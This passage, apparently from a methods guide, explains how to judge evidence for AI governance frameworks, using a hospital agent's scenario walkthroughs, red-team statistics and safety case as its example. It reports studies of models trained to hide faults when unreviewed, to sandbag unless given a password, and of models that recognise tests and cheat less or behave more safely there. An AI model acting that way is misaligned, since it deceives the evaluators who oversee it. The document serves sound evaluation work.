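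The stress test of the NIST framework by Simons and Broniatowski improves on this by leaving the outcome open. They gave their simulated lending staff three awkward cases: a borderline loan refusal with a weak justification, an apparent disparity in lending to a protected group, and a gradual drift towards relying too much on the AI system. The language model playing each role had to work out what to do, who could authorise it and how the action would reduce the risk. Simons and Broniatowski ran each combination of role, system and situation five times and saved all the responses before scoring began. The scoring instructions told the model not to give credit for polish, length or fluent use of the framework's vocabulary.

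The simulated staff were as cooperative as the characters in a walkthrough. All 120 responses received full marks for understanding the role and identifying who was responsible for what. Simons and Broniatowski call this overly optimistic, because real employees know less about who decides what. Even with this advantage, only 57 responses fully met the standard for governance value, and only 22 did so for plausible risk reduction.

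| Simulated role | Responses with full governance value |
|---|---|
| Senior executive | 30 of 30 |
| Line executive | 18 of 30 |
| Middle manager | 6 of 30 |
| System owner | 3 of 30 |

The pattern is partly a result of the scoring rules, which required a response to connect the problem to someone with the authority to act. Executives have that authority by definition, and Simons and Broniatowski don't claim that executives reasoned better. Responses about overreliance on the AI assistant did worst on risk reduction. None of these 20 responses met the full standard, even though the problem was obvious.

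The 120 responses come from only six situations, all of which Simons and Broniatowski wrote. Running a situation again shows how consistently a language model answers it, but not how the framework would do in a seventh situation. This is still better evidence than the hospital group's six scenarios, because the situations were difficult and the framework could fail. It often did, and the paper reports the failures.

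### What six successes out of six are worth

Suppose, generously, that the hospital group had drawn its six scenarios at random. If the framework handles a share p of all possible scenarios, six random ones will all succeed with probability p⁶. Setting p⁶ = 0.05 gives

p = 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 0.61.

A framework that handles less than 61% of scenarios would pass all six less than 5% of the time. Six successes would therefore show, at 95% confidence, only that the success rate is above 61%, so the framework could still fail in more than a third of cases. To show a rate above 90%, the group would need 29 random scenarios with no failures.

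Successes in a walkthrough are weak evidence of coverage if the authors chose the scenarios for their outcomes. Suppose a good framework handles 90% of scenarios and a poor one handles 50%. The good framework would handle all of six randomly chosen scenarios 53% of the time, and the poor one 1.6% of the time. Six successes would therefore be about 34 times as likely with the good framework, which is strong evidence for it. But if the authors keep only scenarios that end well, they will have six successes with either framework, so the successes provide almost no evidence about which one they have.

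### Fifteen scenarios from outsiders

The reviewer now asks two nurses and a pharmacist from another hospital to help. They pair each of the 32 hazards on the merged list with three circumstances: a weekday, a night or weekend, and a computer outage. This gives 96 situations. They pick 15 at random and write each one up as a short case before seeing the framework.

The reviewer also decides in advance what counts as handling a case. The rules must name someone on duty, give that person the authority to act, and make clear what to do given the information available at that moment.

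The framework handles 7 of the 15 cases, or 47%. Three of the eight failures involve hazards that only the independent team had found, so the framework has no rule for them. Three more happen at night or at the weekend, when nobody on duty has the authority to suspend the agent. In the last two, the rules refer the problem to a committee that meets once a month.

With so few cases, the exact 95% interval runs from 21% to 73%. If the true rate were 21%, seven or more successes would occur about 2.5% of the time, as would seven or fewer if it were 73%. The reviewer can rule out that the framework handles nearly all of these situations, but can't tell whether it handles a quarter or two thirds of them. (The 61% above is a one-sided limit. The two-sided method used here would give a lower limit of 54% for six out of six.)

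If the true rate is 47%, six scenarios chosen at random would all succeed only about 1% of the time. The group's perfect score therefore probably reflects how it chose the scenarios, though that doesn't require any dishonesty. Seven of the outsiders' 15 cases were successes, and any six of those would make another perfect set.

The 47% figure gives rare situations the same weight as common ones and leaves out hazards that neither team found. It also covers only the rules as written. A case that the framework handles has reached the assigned level of coverage, but the reviewer still doesn't know whether anyone on the ward would follow the rules.

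### A stress test of university policies

*Stress-testing university AI governance* (Poudyal, 2026) is a real study with a similar approach. It covers 133 public documents from five universities in Western Australia and pairs each university with 15 scenarios, for a total of 75 cases.

The scenarios come in five families: assessment, representation and identity, collaboration, research, and AI that becomes a lasting part of the university's systems. Each family has three scenarios in which the activity stays much the same but the AI works more independently each time. In the assessment family, a student first uses AI to help with a draft, then has it produce the assessed work, and finally leaves it to complete a whole semester's assessments. Poudyal calls these levels augmentation, delegation and autonomous substitution. A table of evidence from 27 sources supports the claim that the capabilities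 exist or are emerging.

Poudyal screened each scenario on eight criteria, including plausibility, relevance to higher education and whether it differed enough from the others. Each criterion was worth up to two points, and a scenario needed at least 12 of 16 points, with no zeros, to pass. The scenarios, documents, scoring guide and decision rules became final on 20 July 2026, the day before scoring began.

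For each case, Poudyal scored the university's documents from 0 to 3 on six points: whether they identify the situation, give someone the authority to decide, are consistent with one another, offer a usable procedure, protect the people affected, and provide for revision. Poudyal didn't add the scores together, because clear principles don't help a student if nobody has the authority to decide the case. A case counts as resolved if the documents prescribe a complete answer. It counts as resolved through "structured discretion" if a named person can decide it using stated criteria and a procedure, and the decision can be reviewed. Nearly all other cases count as indeterminate.

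| Role of the AI | Resolved | Structured discretion | Indeterminate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 2 | 14 | 9 |
| Delegation | 4 | 0 | 21 |
| Autonomous substitution | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Total | 6 | 14 | 55 |

In 50 of the 75 cases, the documents mentioned a responsible role in general terms but did not give that person adequate criteria or a process for deciding. This was the most common weakness, and in 30 of those cases it was the only serious failure. A reviewer who checked only whether the documents named someone would have passed all 50. The hospital's monthly committee has a similar defect, since it is responsible for a problem it can't deal with in time.

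The overall success rate depends heavily on the mix of scenarios. The universities' documents contained a usable answer in 20 of 75 cases, or 27%. Without the autonomous scenarios, which Poudyal describes as stress conditions, not forecasts, the rate is 40%, and for augmentation alone it is 64%. A university could get a better result by writing milder scenarios. The hospital's agents already place orders and change records, so the delegation scenarios are the closest comparison, and the documents contained a usable answer in only 4 of those 25 cases.

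Poudyal's scenarios are better evidence than hand-picked successes, but the screening adds little to their credibility. Every scenario Poudyal kept scored 15 or 16 out of 16, far above the pass mark, and the screen was internal. Such scores could mean that the scenarios were uniformly excellent or that the marking was generous. Poudyal does not claim that the screen validates the scenarios externally.

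Poudyal also worked alone, so nobody knows whether a second person would have scored the documents the same way. Fixing the scenarios before scoring prevents later adjustments, but someone who already knows the documents can still write scenarios that the documents will fail. Critics can pick cases that suit their argument just as defenders can, which is why the hospital's reviewer used a random draw. The universities may also have internal procedures that aren't public, or staff who improvise well. The finding that 73% of cases were indeterminate applies only to public documents under a strict standard, and it would be wrong to quote it as the rate at which the universities mishandle AI.

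### What happens when real people play the scenario

In a tabletop exercise, the people who would have to respond to an incident talk it through together while an organiser feeds them news of it. The participants have to work out the response themselves, although the organiser still writes the scenario.

Their answers can differ from what the author expected. Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues (2026), in *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education*, draw lessons from 25 exercises with 743 trainees, mostly university students. Designers who rushed the specification tended to produce exercises that seemed to work on paper but stalled when run, because a team missed an action the designer had considered obvious. The hospital pharmacist's decision to open the patient's details could easily be such an action.

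Exercises still have a selection problem. Vykopal and colleagues found that designers who relied on intuition, without first investigating what the trainees needed, tended to cover their own interests instead of the trainees' gaps. *Designing and conducting tabletop exercises to assess public health preparedness* (Dausey, Buehler and Lurie, 2007) draws on 31 exercises with American health departments and recommends building exercises around recurring problems, such as unclear responsibilities, instead of particular scenarios. An anthrax scenario and an influenza scenario may both test whether people know who is in charge. In the hospital, three of the eight failures had the same cause, so the group has fewer separate problems than failures.

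Reviews of tabletop exercises support using them to find gaps, but contain little evidence that they improve performance in a real emergency. In *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025) note that earlier studies found exercises helpful for identifying weaknesses in emergency plans, but that research on how they affect real responses remains underdeveloped. Only six of the 15 studies in their review gave enough information to meet more than half of the quality criteria. Most of the exercises aimed to train people or improve plans, and few aimed to hold an organisation to account. An exercise for accountability needs standardised measures to make results comparable over time or between organisations.

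*Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness* (Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 studies of exercises for events such as bombings and major crashes. Ten measured how participants reacted to the exercise, ten measured what they learned, and eight measured how they performed during it. Only two measured what participants did afterwards, and only three measured results for the organisation or the emergency response.

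One of those studies comes closest to providing evidence from a real emergency. Health and emergency staff in England took part in an exercise about a terrorist attack shortly before the Manchester Arena bombing, and participants later reported using what they had learned. The exercise may well have helped, but the study had no comparison group, and people who had just trained for an attack might credit the training whether or not it made a difference.

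Evidence is similarly scarce in cybersecurity. For *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (2024), Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues screened 140 papers and reviewed 14. Six of the 14 evaluated the exercise itself, but none of those six used a specific research method. Three addressed assessing participants.

The hospital group should still run an exercise. It could give the 15 cases to staff who work nights and weekends, without telling them what the framework requires, and record where they get stuck. This would take little effort and could uncover rules that nobody on the ward knows about, but it would not show that staff would do the same on a real night shift. Back-tests on real incidents and planned comparisons between wards can provide stronger evidence.

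### Questions to ask about any set of scenarios

A reviewer can judge most walkthroughs by asking who wrote the scenarios, when they became final, how the authors sampled them, whether any failed, and what the organisation changed afterwards.

The last question matters because a set of scenarios that leads to no changes has served mainly as publicity. But once a group has changed its framework to fix the failures, it can't use the same scenarios to test the new version. If the hospital group lets the night manager suspend the agent, three failures become successes and the score rises to 10 out of 15. The group should make the change, but it shouldn't report a 67% success rate, because it wrote the new rule after seeing those cases. To measure the new rate, it needs a new sample from the remaining 81 situations.

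| Question | An answer that adds weight | The hospital group's six scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote them? | People who had not seen the rules and have no stake in the result | The authors of the framework |
| When did they become final? | Before anyone tried them on the framework, with a dated copy to prove it | The authors revised the stories and the rules together |
| How did the authors sample them? | A random draw from a pool that they describe | The authors chose them and kept no record of discarded drafts |
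| Did any fail? | Some did, and the report lists every one | None |
| What changed afterwards? | The organisation repaired the rules and tested them on new scenarios | Nothing |

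## Judging a red-team study

In the hospital group's red-team study, an automated scorer flagged none of version 3.2's responses to the 520 prompts as harmful. The group reports this to its board as a failure rate of 0%.

If one prompt had made the agent order penicillin for a patient with a recorded allergy, and the testers could repeat it, the group would know that the agent can do this, however many harmless outputs it also produced. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, note that teams often use red teaming as an "existence proof", which produces examples of bad behaviour without measuring how common it is. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, quantifies the strength of such evidence. If the testers would report this failure by mistake only once in 100 studies, a report of a reproduced failure is up to 100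 times as likely with an agent that is capable of it as with one that isn't.

The hospital group tested for failures and found none, which is called a null result. A null result can't show that the agent is incapable of harm, because an agent that fails very rarely would usually get through 520 prompts without failing. But it can put an upper bound on how often the agent is likely to fail, which is still useful to a reviewer.

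### How often the agent could still fail

The calculation for the six scenarios works here too. If the agent produces a harmful output with probability p on each prompt, independently of the others, the highest failure rate that n clean prompts leave plausible comes from setting the chance of a clean result to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The answer is therefore close to 3/n. This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out in 1983 in an article called *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

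For 520 prompts the limit is 0.57%, or one in 174. If the true rate were any higher, the agent would have had less than a 5% chance of a clean result. The hospital's agents take about two million actions a year, so a rate of 0.57% would mean about 11,400 harmful actions a year. The true number could be zero, but a board that reads "0%" will not realise that the study is also compatible with thousands.

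Even this limit applies to the wards only if the agent fails at the same rate there as in the test. The prompts may be much harder than ordinary dictation, in which case the agent would fail less often on the wards. It could also fail more often, for example if it mixes up patients who share a surname and none of the 520 prompts included such a pair. The clean result would then set no limit on those failures.

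Kaur compared two public sets of adversarial prompts, AdvBench (also 520 prompts) and HarmBench (400), with 9,089 real questions people had asked chatbots. The adversarial prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real questions, so a hospital can't assume that a rate measured on such prompts applies to its own staff. This difference isn't a fault in tests meant to imitate attackers, and Kaur had no large collection of real attacks to compare the prompts with.

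### How much a clean result should change a reviewer's estimate

To calculate the likelihood ratio of a null result, the reviewer has to choose two failure rates, one that would make the agent unsafe (pᵤ) and one that would be acceptable (pₛ). The ratio after n clean prompts is

[(1 − pᵤ) / (1 − pₛ)]ⁿ.

Kaur, of APIsec Research Labs, usually sets the acceptable rate at half the unsafe one, because a 50% reduction is the improvement most often claimed in safety reports. For rates of 0.001 and 0.0005, the ratio is (0.999/0.9995)⁵²⁰, or 0.77. A reviewer who thought there was a 50% chance that the agent was unsafe should lower that to 44%. If "acceptable" means that the agent almost never causes harm, the ratio is 0.59 and the estimate falls to 37%.

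The result depends heavily on how rare the harm is:

| Unsafe rate against acceptable rate | Ratio after 520 clean prompts | A 50% estimate becomes | Ratio after one failure in 520 | A 50% estimate becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% against 0.5% | 0.07 | 7% | 0.15 | 13% |
| 0.1% against 0.05% | 0.77 | 44% | 1.54 | 61% |
| 0.01% against 0.005% | 0.97 | 49% | 1.95 | 66% |

In the first row, even a single failure counts in the agent's favour. An agent with a 1% failure rate would produce about five harmful outputs in 520 prompts, so just one suggests a lower rate. Kaur correctly points out that the clean result is stronger evidence by a factor of 1.4, but both results favour the safer agent, so the figure does not support the claim that a clean test outweighs a failure.

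The same formula gives the number of clean prompts needed for a chosen ratio τ:

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − pᵤ) / (1 − pₛ)].

How small τ has to be depends on how costly it would be to approve an unsafe agent. Kaur's table of sample sizes, again with the acceptable rate at half the unsafe one, covers several possible standards:

| What the group wants to claim after a clean result | Unsafe rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
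|---|---|---|---|---|
| An upper limit on the failure rate | Any number | Any number | Any number | Any number |
| The odds that the agent is unsafe have halved | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| An unsafe agent would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds have fallen tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| The odds have fallen a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

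These figures follow from the formulas. If the unsafe rate is 1%, the hospital's 520 prompts support every claim except the last. At 0.1% or below, they support only an upper limit on the rate.

Reversing the calculation gives the harm rate below which a clean test is too weak, however the testers choose their prompts. If N is the largest number of independent prompts a group can run, and the acceptable rate is a fraction r of the unsafe one, the boundary is approximately

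−ln τ / [N(1 − r)].

This is about 0.0014% when N = 100,000, r = 0.5 and the reviewer asks only for the odds to halve. In the hospital, a rate just below that could still mean 27 harmful actions a year. Kaur concludes that, for harms this rare, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

The 100,000 figure is an assumption, though, and a company with cheap automated testing could run far more tests. But it usually can't produce that many independent prompts or score the results reliably. Kaur's result is best read as a way to calculate what a given budget can achieve, and "no feasible benchmark" as a statement about one particular budget.

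Kaur also audited eight public test suites, with between 250 and 2,100 prompts each. If one model had a harm rate of 1% and another had half that, the chance of detecting the difference ranged from 15% with XSTest to 59% with SafetyBench. An 80% chance would require about 3,679 prompts per model. It is easier to show that a single model's failure rate is below a given limit. On seven of the eight suites, a model with a 1% harm rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing without a failure. A model with a 0.1% harm rate would pass AdvBench without a failure 59% of the time.

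The audit used only the size of each suite and assumed the harm rates, so it doesn't rank the suites by quality. The suites also measure different things. XSTest uses 250 safe prompts to check whether a model refuses too often, while SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test.

### Why telling agents apart matters more than attack success

Red-team reports usually lead with an attack success rate, the share of attempts that provoked the targeted behaviour. But a test that provokes harm in nearly every unsafe agent is useless if it also does so in nearly every acceptable one.

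Kaur therefore replaces the two failure rates in the formula with the probability that the test finds harm if the agent is unsafe (q₁) and the probability that it does so if the agent is acceptable (q₀). If a skilled team's campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe agents and 10% of acceptable ones, but fails against the hospital's agent, the likelihood ratio is (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.1), or 0.11. Kaur expresses this as 3.17 bits of evidence, where each bit halves the odds that the agent is unsafe. With a fixed set of prompts and failure rates of 0.001 for unsafe agents and 0.0005 for acceptable ones, it would take about 4,400 clean results to provide the same amount of evidence.

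If the campaign succeeds against 90% of both kinds of agent, its failure provides no evidence at all. At 90% and 85%, five separate campaigns provide 2.92 bits between them, less than one campaign of the better kind. (A caption in Kaur's paper says that these last two results differ by two orders of magnitude, which is wrong. Per campaign, the better test provides about five times as much evidence.)

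Kaur's rates are invented for illustration, but Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with real models in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*. They trained five models to have a hidden fault, such as leaving out obvious dangers or doing only part of a task. The fault appeared only when the model's instructions indicated that nobody would review its answers. They also trained five matching models without the faults. They tried ten ways of provoking the faults and collected 100 responses per model for each. The models with and without the faults showed the bad behaviour at indistinguishable rates, so the tests could not help a reviewer tell them apart.

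To measure q₁, testers need a positive control, a system they know has the fault. Suppose the hospital group had withdrawn version 2.9 of the agent because it often placed orders in the wrong record. The group could run the 520 prompts on that version with the same scorer. If the test found nothing wrong with version 2.9 either, the clean result for version 3.2 would be worthless as evidence about wrong-patient orders. The group would also need a version it has good reason to consider acceptable, to measure how often the test raises a false alarm.

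Researchers already build such controls. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained models to underperform on purpose unless they received a password. The team could use the password to show the models' real abilities, which proved that the fault was there. *AuditBench* (2026) is a collection of models with known hidden behaviours for comparing auditing tools. It cites an earlier exercise in which three of four teams found a model's hidden objective without being told beforehand what it was.

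Three successes among four teams give an estimated q₁ of 75%, but with so few teams the 95% interval runs from 19% to 99%. The exercise also doesn't measure how often a team would report a hidden objective in a model that had none. And using a control with an obvious fault makes a test look more sensitive than it would be to a subtle fault. Even so, a rough measurement is better than none, and Kaur finds that developers routinely build reference models but almost never report how often their tests catch them.

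### Counting the trials

The formulas need the number of independent trials, which can be much smaller than the number of prompts.

An expert who sends the agent 100 messages, choosing each one based on the last reply, has run one trial, because the messages aren't independent. A second trial requires a different tester, or at least a fresh random start, with nothing carried over from the first. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the method in their own favour by counting each message as a trial.

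Fixed sets of prompts have a milder form of the problem. Suppose the hospital's testers wrote 52 templates and varied each one ten times. If the agent handles one version of a template well, it will probably handle the other nine well too, so they add less information than nine unrelated prompts would. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so the 520 prompts are worth about 274.

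This correction is approximate. The rule of three with 274 gives an upper limit of 1.1%, while the beta-binomial, a model for grouped data that Kaur recommends, gives 0.82%. Under the beta-binomial, the clean result would allow about 16,400 harmful actions a year instead of 11,400, and the likelihood ratio would rise from 0.77 to 0.83.

Published reports often leave out what readers need for this calculation. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers collected five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, but the card omits the number of harmful responses, so readers can't work out how often a user would get one.

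### Deciding what counts as harmful

An attack success rate also depends on how many tries each attack gets and on who decides whether it worked. Chouldechova and her colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, examine a study that reported 89% success for one method and 31% for another. The first method got 392 tries at each goal and counted as successful if any of them worked, while the second got one try. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. The two figures therefore don't show which method is better.

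The prompts may not be requests for anything harmful. One set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the set's ten prompts about political activities clearly broke the policy it was meant to test.

Scoring errors can make equally safe systems look different. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

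(share of harmful outputs the scorer catches × α) + (share of harmless outputs it wrongly flags × (1 − α)).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the scorer is 80% accurate on both. But the measured success rates are 46% and 60%, because the scorer misses more harmful outputs from the first system and wrongly flags more harmless outputs from the second.

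*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only 5 developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or let the software that scored the outputs decide what counted as harmful.

They then used eight common scoring methods on the same outputs from two models. For one model, the measured success rate was 1.9% with HarmBench's classifier and 7.7% with OpenAI's moderation tool. The HarmBench classifier made that model look safer than the other, while the moderation tool made it look less safe. The paper's first author, working alone, also labeled the outputs and found little difference between the models. Because these labels came from one person, they are a useful reference but not definitive.

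A scorer that misses harm is a particular problem for a null result. The HarmBench classifier flagged only 27 of the 48 outputs that the human reader considered harmful, or 56%. If the hospital's scorer did no better, the upper limit on the failure rate would rise from 0.57% to about 1%, or about 20,000 actions a year. It might well do worse, because software that searches for offensive or dangerous language can't distinguish a tenfold overdose from an ordinary order. The group therefore needs clinicians to score a sample of the outputs.

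### A coverage score that measures something else

Some red-team reports include a number that seems to answer the reviewer's main question. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a "Coverage Score" for its automated testing tool. The score is the number of preset threat categories, such as data exfiltration and inappropriate tool use, in which the tool found at least one failure. The tool found 47 failures in one model and scored six out of six.

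The score is useful for checking whether a search keeps finding the same kind of problem. When Wei and colleagues removed the rule that made their tool search every category, it still found 44 failures, but in only two of the six categories.

The share of categories in which testers found a failure would be a badly misleading measure of how much risk they have dealt with. Six failures, one in each category, would give the same perfect score as 47, and hazards outside the six categories wouldn't affect the score at all. A study that found no failures, like the hospital's, would score zero even if the agent were completely safe.

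### When the model recognises the test

All of these calculations assume that the agent behaves the same way in a test as on the wards. Current models can often tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 transcripts as coming from one or the other. Each model's score was how often it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones.

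Li and colleagues measured only whether models can recognise a test, not whether they act on it. The evidence on that second question is mixed:

- In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the forum writer peralice describes a task that tempts models to cheat. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%. The writer did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.
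- *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, found that the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous tasks when its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% when it didn't. This is only a correlation, and the model may simply have been more suspicious of tasks in which the danger was obvious.
- Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite pattern at OpenAI. All six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for did: the correct purpose and an incorrect one shifted its performance substantially in opposite directions.

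A reviewer therefore can't correct for test recognition by applying a standard discount to the results. Searching the model's written reasoning for signs of suspicion won't establish how much recognition affected the results either. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), models may behave more safely in tests without mentioning that they are being tested, and adding or removing remarks about being tested has had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models.

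Test recognition can also distort a comparison between an old version and a new one. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) discusses training by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced covert behaviour in tests but also made the models more aware of their situation. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from recognising the tests. Similarly, if an old, faulty agent used as a positive control doesn't recognise the test but the new one does, the control's results will make the test look more sensitive than it is.

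Developers report how often models recognise that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic found signs in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model privately treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction, and a reader needs that to adjust the audit's findings. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

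A more promising response is to make the test resemble real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut them off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. The model showed signs of recognising a test about as rarely as models did in real use. The method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases where the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed substantially after release. A set of difficult prompts, chosen because earlier models had failed on them, correctly predicted the direction in 7.

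The method predicts exact rates less well. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of what happened, but one kind of misbehaviour was 21 times as common as predicted. Overall, the forecasts for the newest model were no more accurate than assuming nothing would change. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, and a hospital whose agents work inside a complicated records system could face the same problem. The group could still replay last month's consultations through version 3.2 in a copy of the records, where no order reaches a patient.

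### Whether skilled testers can escape these limits

Professional red-teamers may object that nobody looks for rare failures by sending prompts at random. A good tester studies the agent, guesses where it is weak and concentrates on those weaknesses, so a few hours of expert work can be more useful than 100,000 fixed prompts.

Kaur's formula already allows for this. A skilled campaign has a high q₁, so one failed campaign can provide as much evidence as thousands of clean prompts. But the testers have to use controls to show that their q₁ is high and their q₀ is low, because a report that experts tried hard and found nothing doesn't give a reviewer either number.

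A stronger form of the objection is that clever sampling can sometimes estimate probabilities far too small for random testing. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They allowed each method about 65,000 runs of the model, too few for random sampling to be useful. Their best methods beat random sampling by drawing inputs that were more likely to produce the rare output, then giving each result less weight to compensate for having favoured it.

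Kaur says a result of this kind could overturn the limits on benchmarks. So far the method has worked only in very small models, with inputs that follow an exact mathematical description and a single word or word fragment as the target. Nobody has such a description of what doctors say on a ward. The method also depends on finding inputs that cause the failure, so it is likely to give zero when the search finds none.

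The hospital can still use a simple version of the idea. Suppose one action in 1,000 takes place while two patients' records are open, and the group runs 520 independent tests of this situation without a failure. The upper limit of 0.57% then applies to about 2,000 actions a year, which leaves at most about 11 harmful ones. This is a much tighter bound than 11,400, but it doesn't cover the other 1,998,000 actions. Targeted testing works well for hazards the group has already identified, so its value depends on the quality of the hazard list.

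### What a red-team study should report

Kaur proposes a reporting template with 22 entries and says that developers already have most of the information needed to complete it. In nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the documents gave enough information to correct for related prompts.

A reviewer can manage with a shorter list, which also takes in the advice of Chouldechova, Wan and their colleagues on scoring:

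| Minimum to report | The hospital group's study |
|---|---|
| The hazard tested, and the failure rates that would count as unsafe and acceptable, fixed in advance | "Harmful output", with no rates |
| The system tested and its permissions | Version 3.2, permissions not stated |
| What counts as one trial, how many there were, and how many responses each one produced | 520 prompts, one response each |
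| How many templates the prompts came from, and how closely related their results are | Not reported; the testers mentioned 52 templates when the reviewer asked |
| The exact number of failures, with an upper limit on the rate | 0 failures, no upper limit |
| The definition of harm, the scoring method, and how often the scorer recognises known harmful outputs | An automated scorer that nobody had checked |
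| How often the test finds harm in a system known to be faulty, and in one believed to be acceptable | No controls |
| The likelihood ratio of the result | Not reported |
| How the prompts differ from real use, and any evidence that the model recognised the test | Not reported |

The missing controls matter most because without them nobody knows whether the test could have found the fault, whereas the group can calculate an upper limit from numbers it already has.

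### What the study shows about the framework

Even a perfect study of the agent wouldn't settle most of the coverage claim. The number of harmful actions that reach patients each year is the number of actions, multiplied by the agent's failure rate, multiplied by the share of failures that the hospital's staff and rules don't stop. The red-team study puts a limit only on the failure rate. Of the 11,400 possible harmful actions, 114 would reach patients if pharmacists and other controls stopped 99% of failures, and all of them would if the controls stopped none. No pharmacist reviews changes to an allergy list, so the share of those failures that is stopped may be closer to 0% than to 99%.

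If the framework requires a red-team test before each new version goes live, a dated report of the study does show that the test ran, which puts this control at the operating level of coverage. A positive control could raise it to the effective level by showing that the test would have caught a faulty version.

The reviewer could have learned more about the staff from a failure, by checking whether the testers' report reached the AI safety lead, how long that took, and whether anyone suspended the agent or changed a rule. To find out how staff would respond, the group needs to examine real failures on its wards or have an auditor plant failures there.

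## Judging a safety case

The hospital group's last piece of evidence is its safety case, a 40-page document concluding that version 3.2 of the agent is safe enough for the adult wards. It cites the six scenarios, the 520 prompts and routine records such as the pharmacists' log. The reviewer has already judged the scenarios and the prompts, so the main task left is to judge the reasoning that connects them to the conclusion.

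### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

A safety case starts with a claim about the system. Its writers divide that claim into smaller ones and argue that these are enough to establish it. They repeat this until each claim is small enough to support directly with evidence, such as a test result or a log.

This is part of the hospital's case, under the claim that wrong-patient orders will rarely reach patients:

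| Smaller claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The agent rarely places an order in the wrong record | 520 prompts produced no harmful output | Nobody has checked whether the scorer recognises a wrong-patient order |
| A pharmacist signs off every agent-placed drug order before release | Last month's log | Orders placed during a computer outage may never enter the log |
| A pharmacist who checks an order will notice that it is in the wrong record | The third scenario | The pharmacist's screen may show the agent's own summary, which would match the wrong record |

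The table has no column for arguments, and the hospital's case contains none at this level. When the reviewer tries to write one, they find nothing in the case that connects the second claim, about pharmacists who sign, to the third, about pharmacists who check. All three claims could therefore be true even if pharmacists approve orders without reading them.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) uses Assurance 2.0, a demanding method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed. Reviewers search for defeaters at every step, and the case is finished only when no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion. A smaller doubt may remain if the writers have assessed the risk it leaves, told the people who need to know and had someone accept that risk.

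Small doubts about each step of a safety case can add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. Suppose a case has 12 steps, the conclusion needs all of them, and the reviewer is 95% sure of each. The chance that at least one step fails is at most the sum of the doubts, 12 × 5% = 60%. The reviewer should therefore be between 40% and 95% sure that the whole argument holds, and about 54% sure if the doubts are independent (0.95¹²). Confidence should be closer to 95% when the steps share a few assumptions, because they then tend to fail together.

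This is the probability that the argument holds, which can be lower than the probability that the system is safe. An agent may be safe even if its owner has made a poor argument for its safety.

### From "follows our framework" to "safe enough"

The main argument of the hospital's case has two premises:

> Version 3.2 of the agent follows our framework.
>
> No system that follows our framework is unacceptably risky.
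>
> Therefore, version 3.2 is not unacceptably risky.

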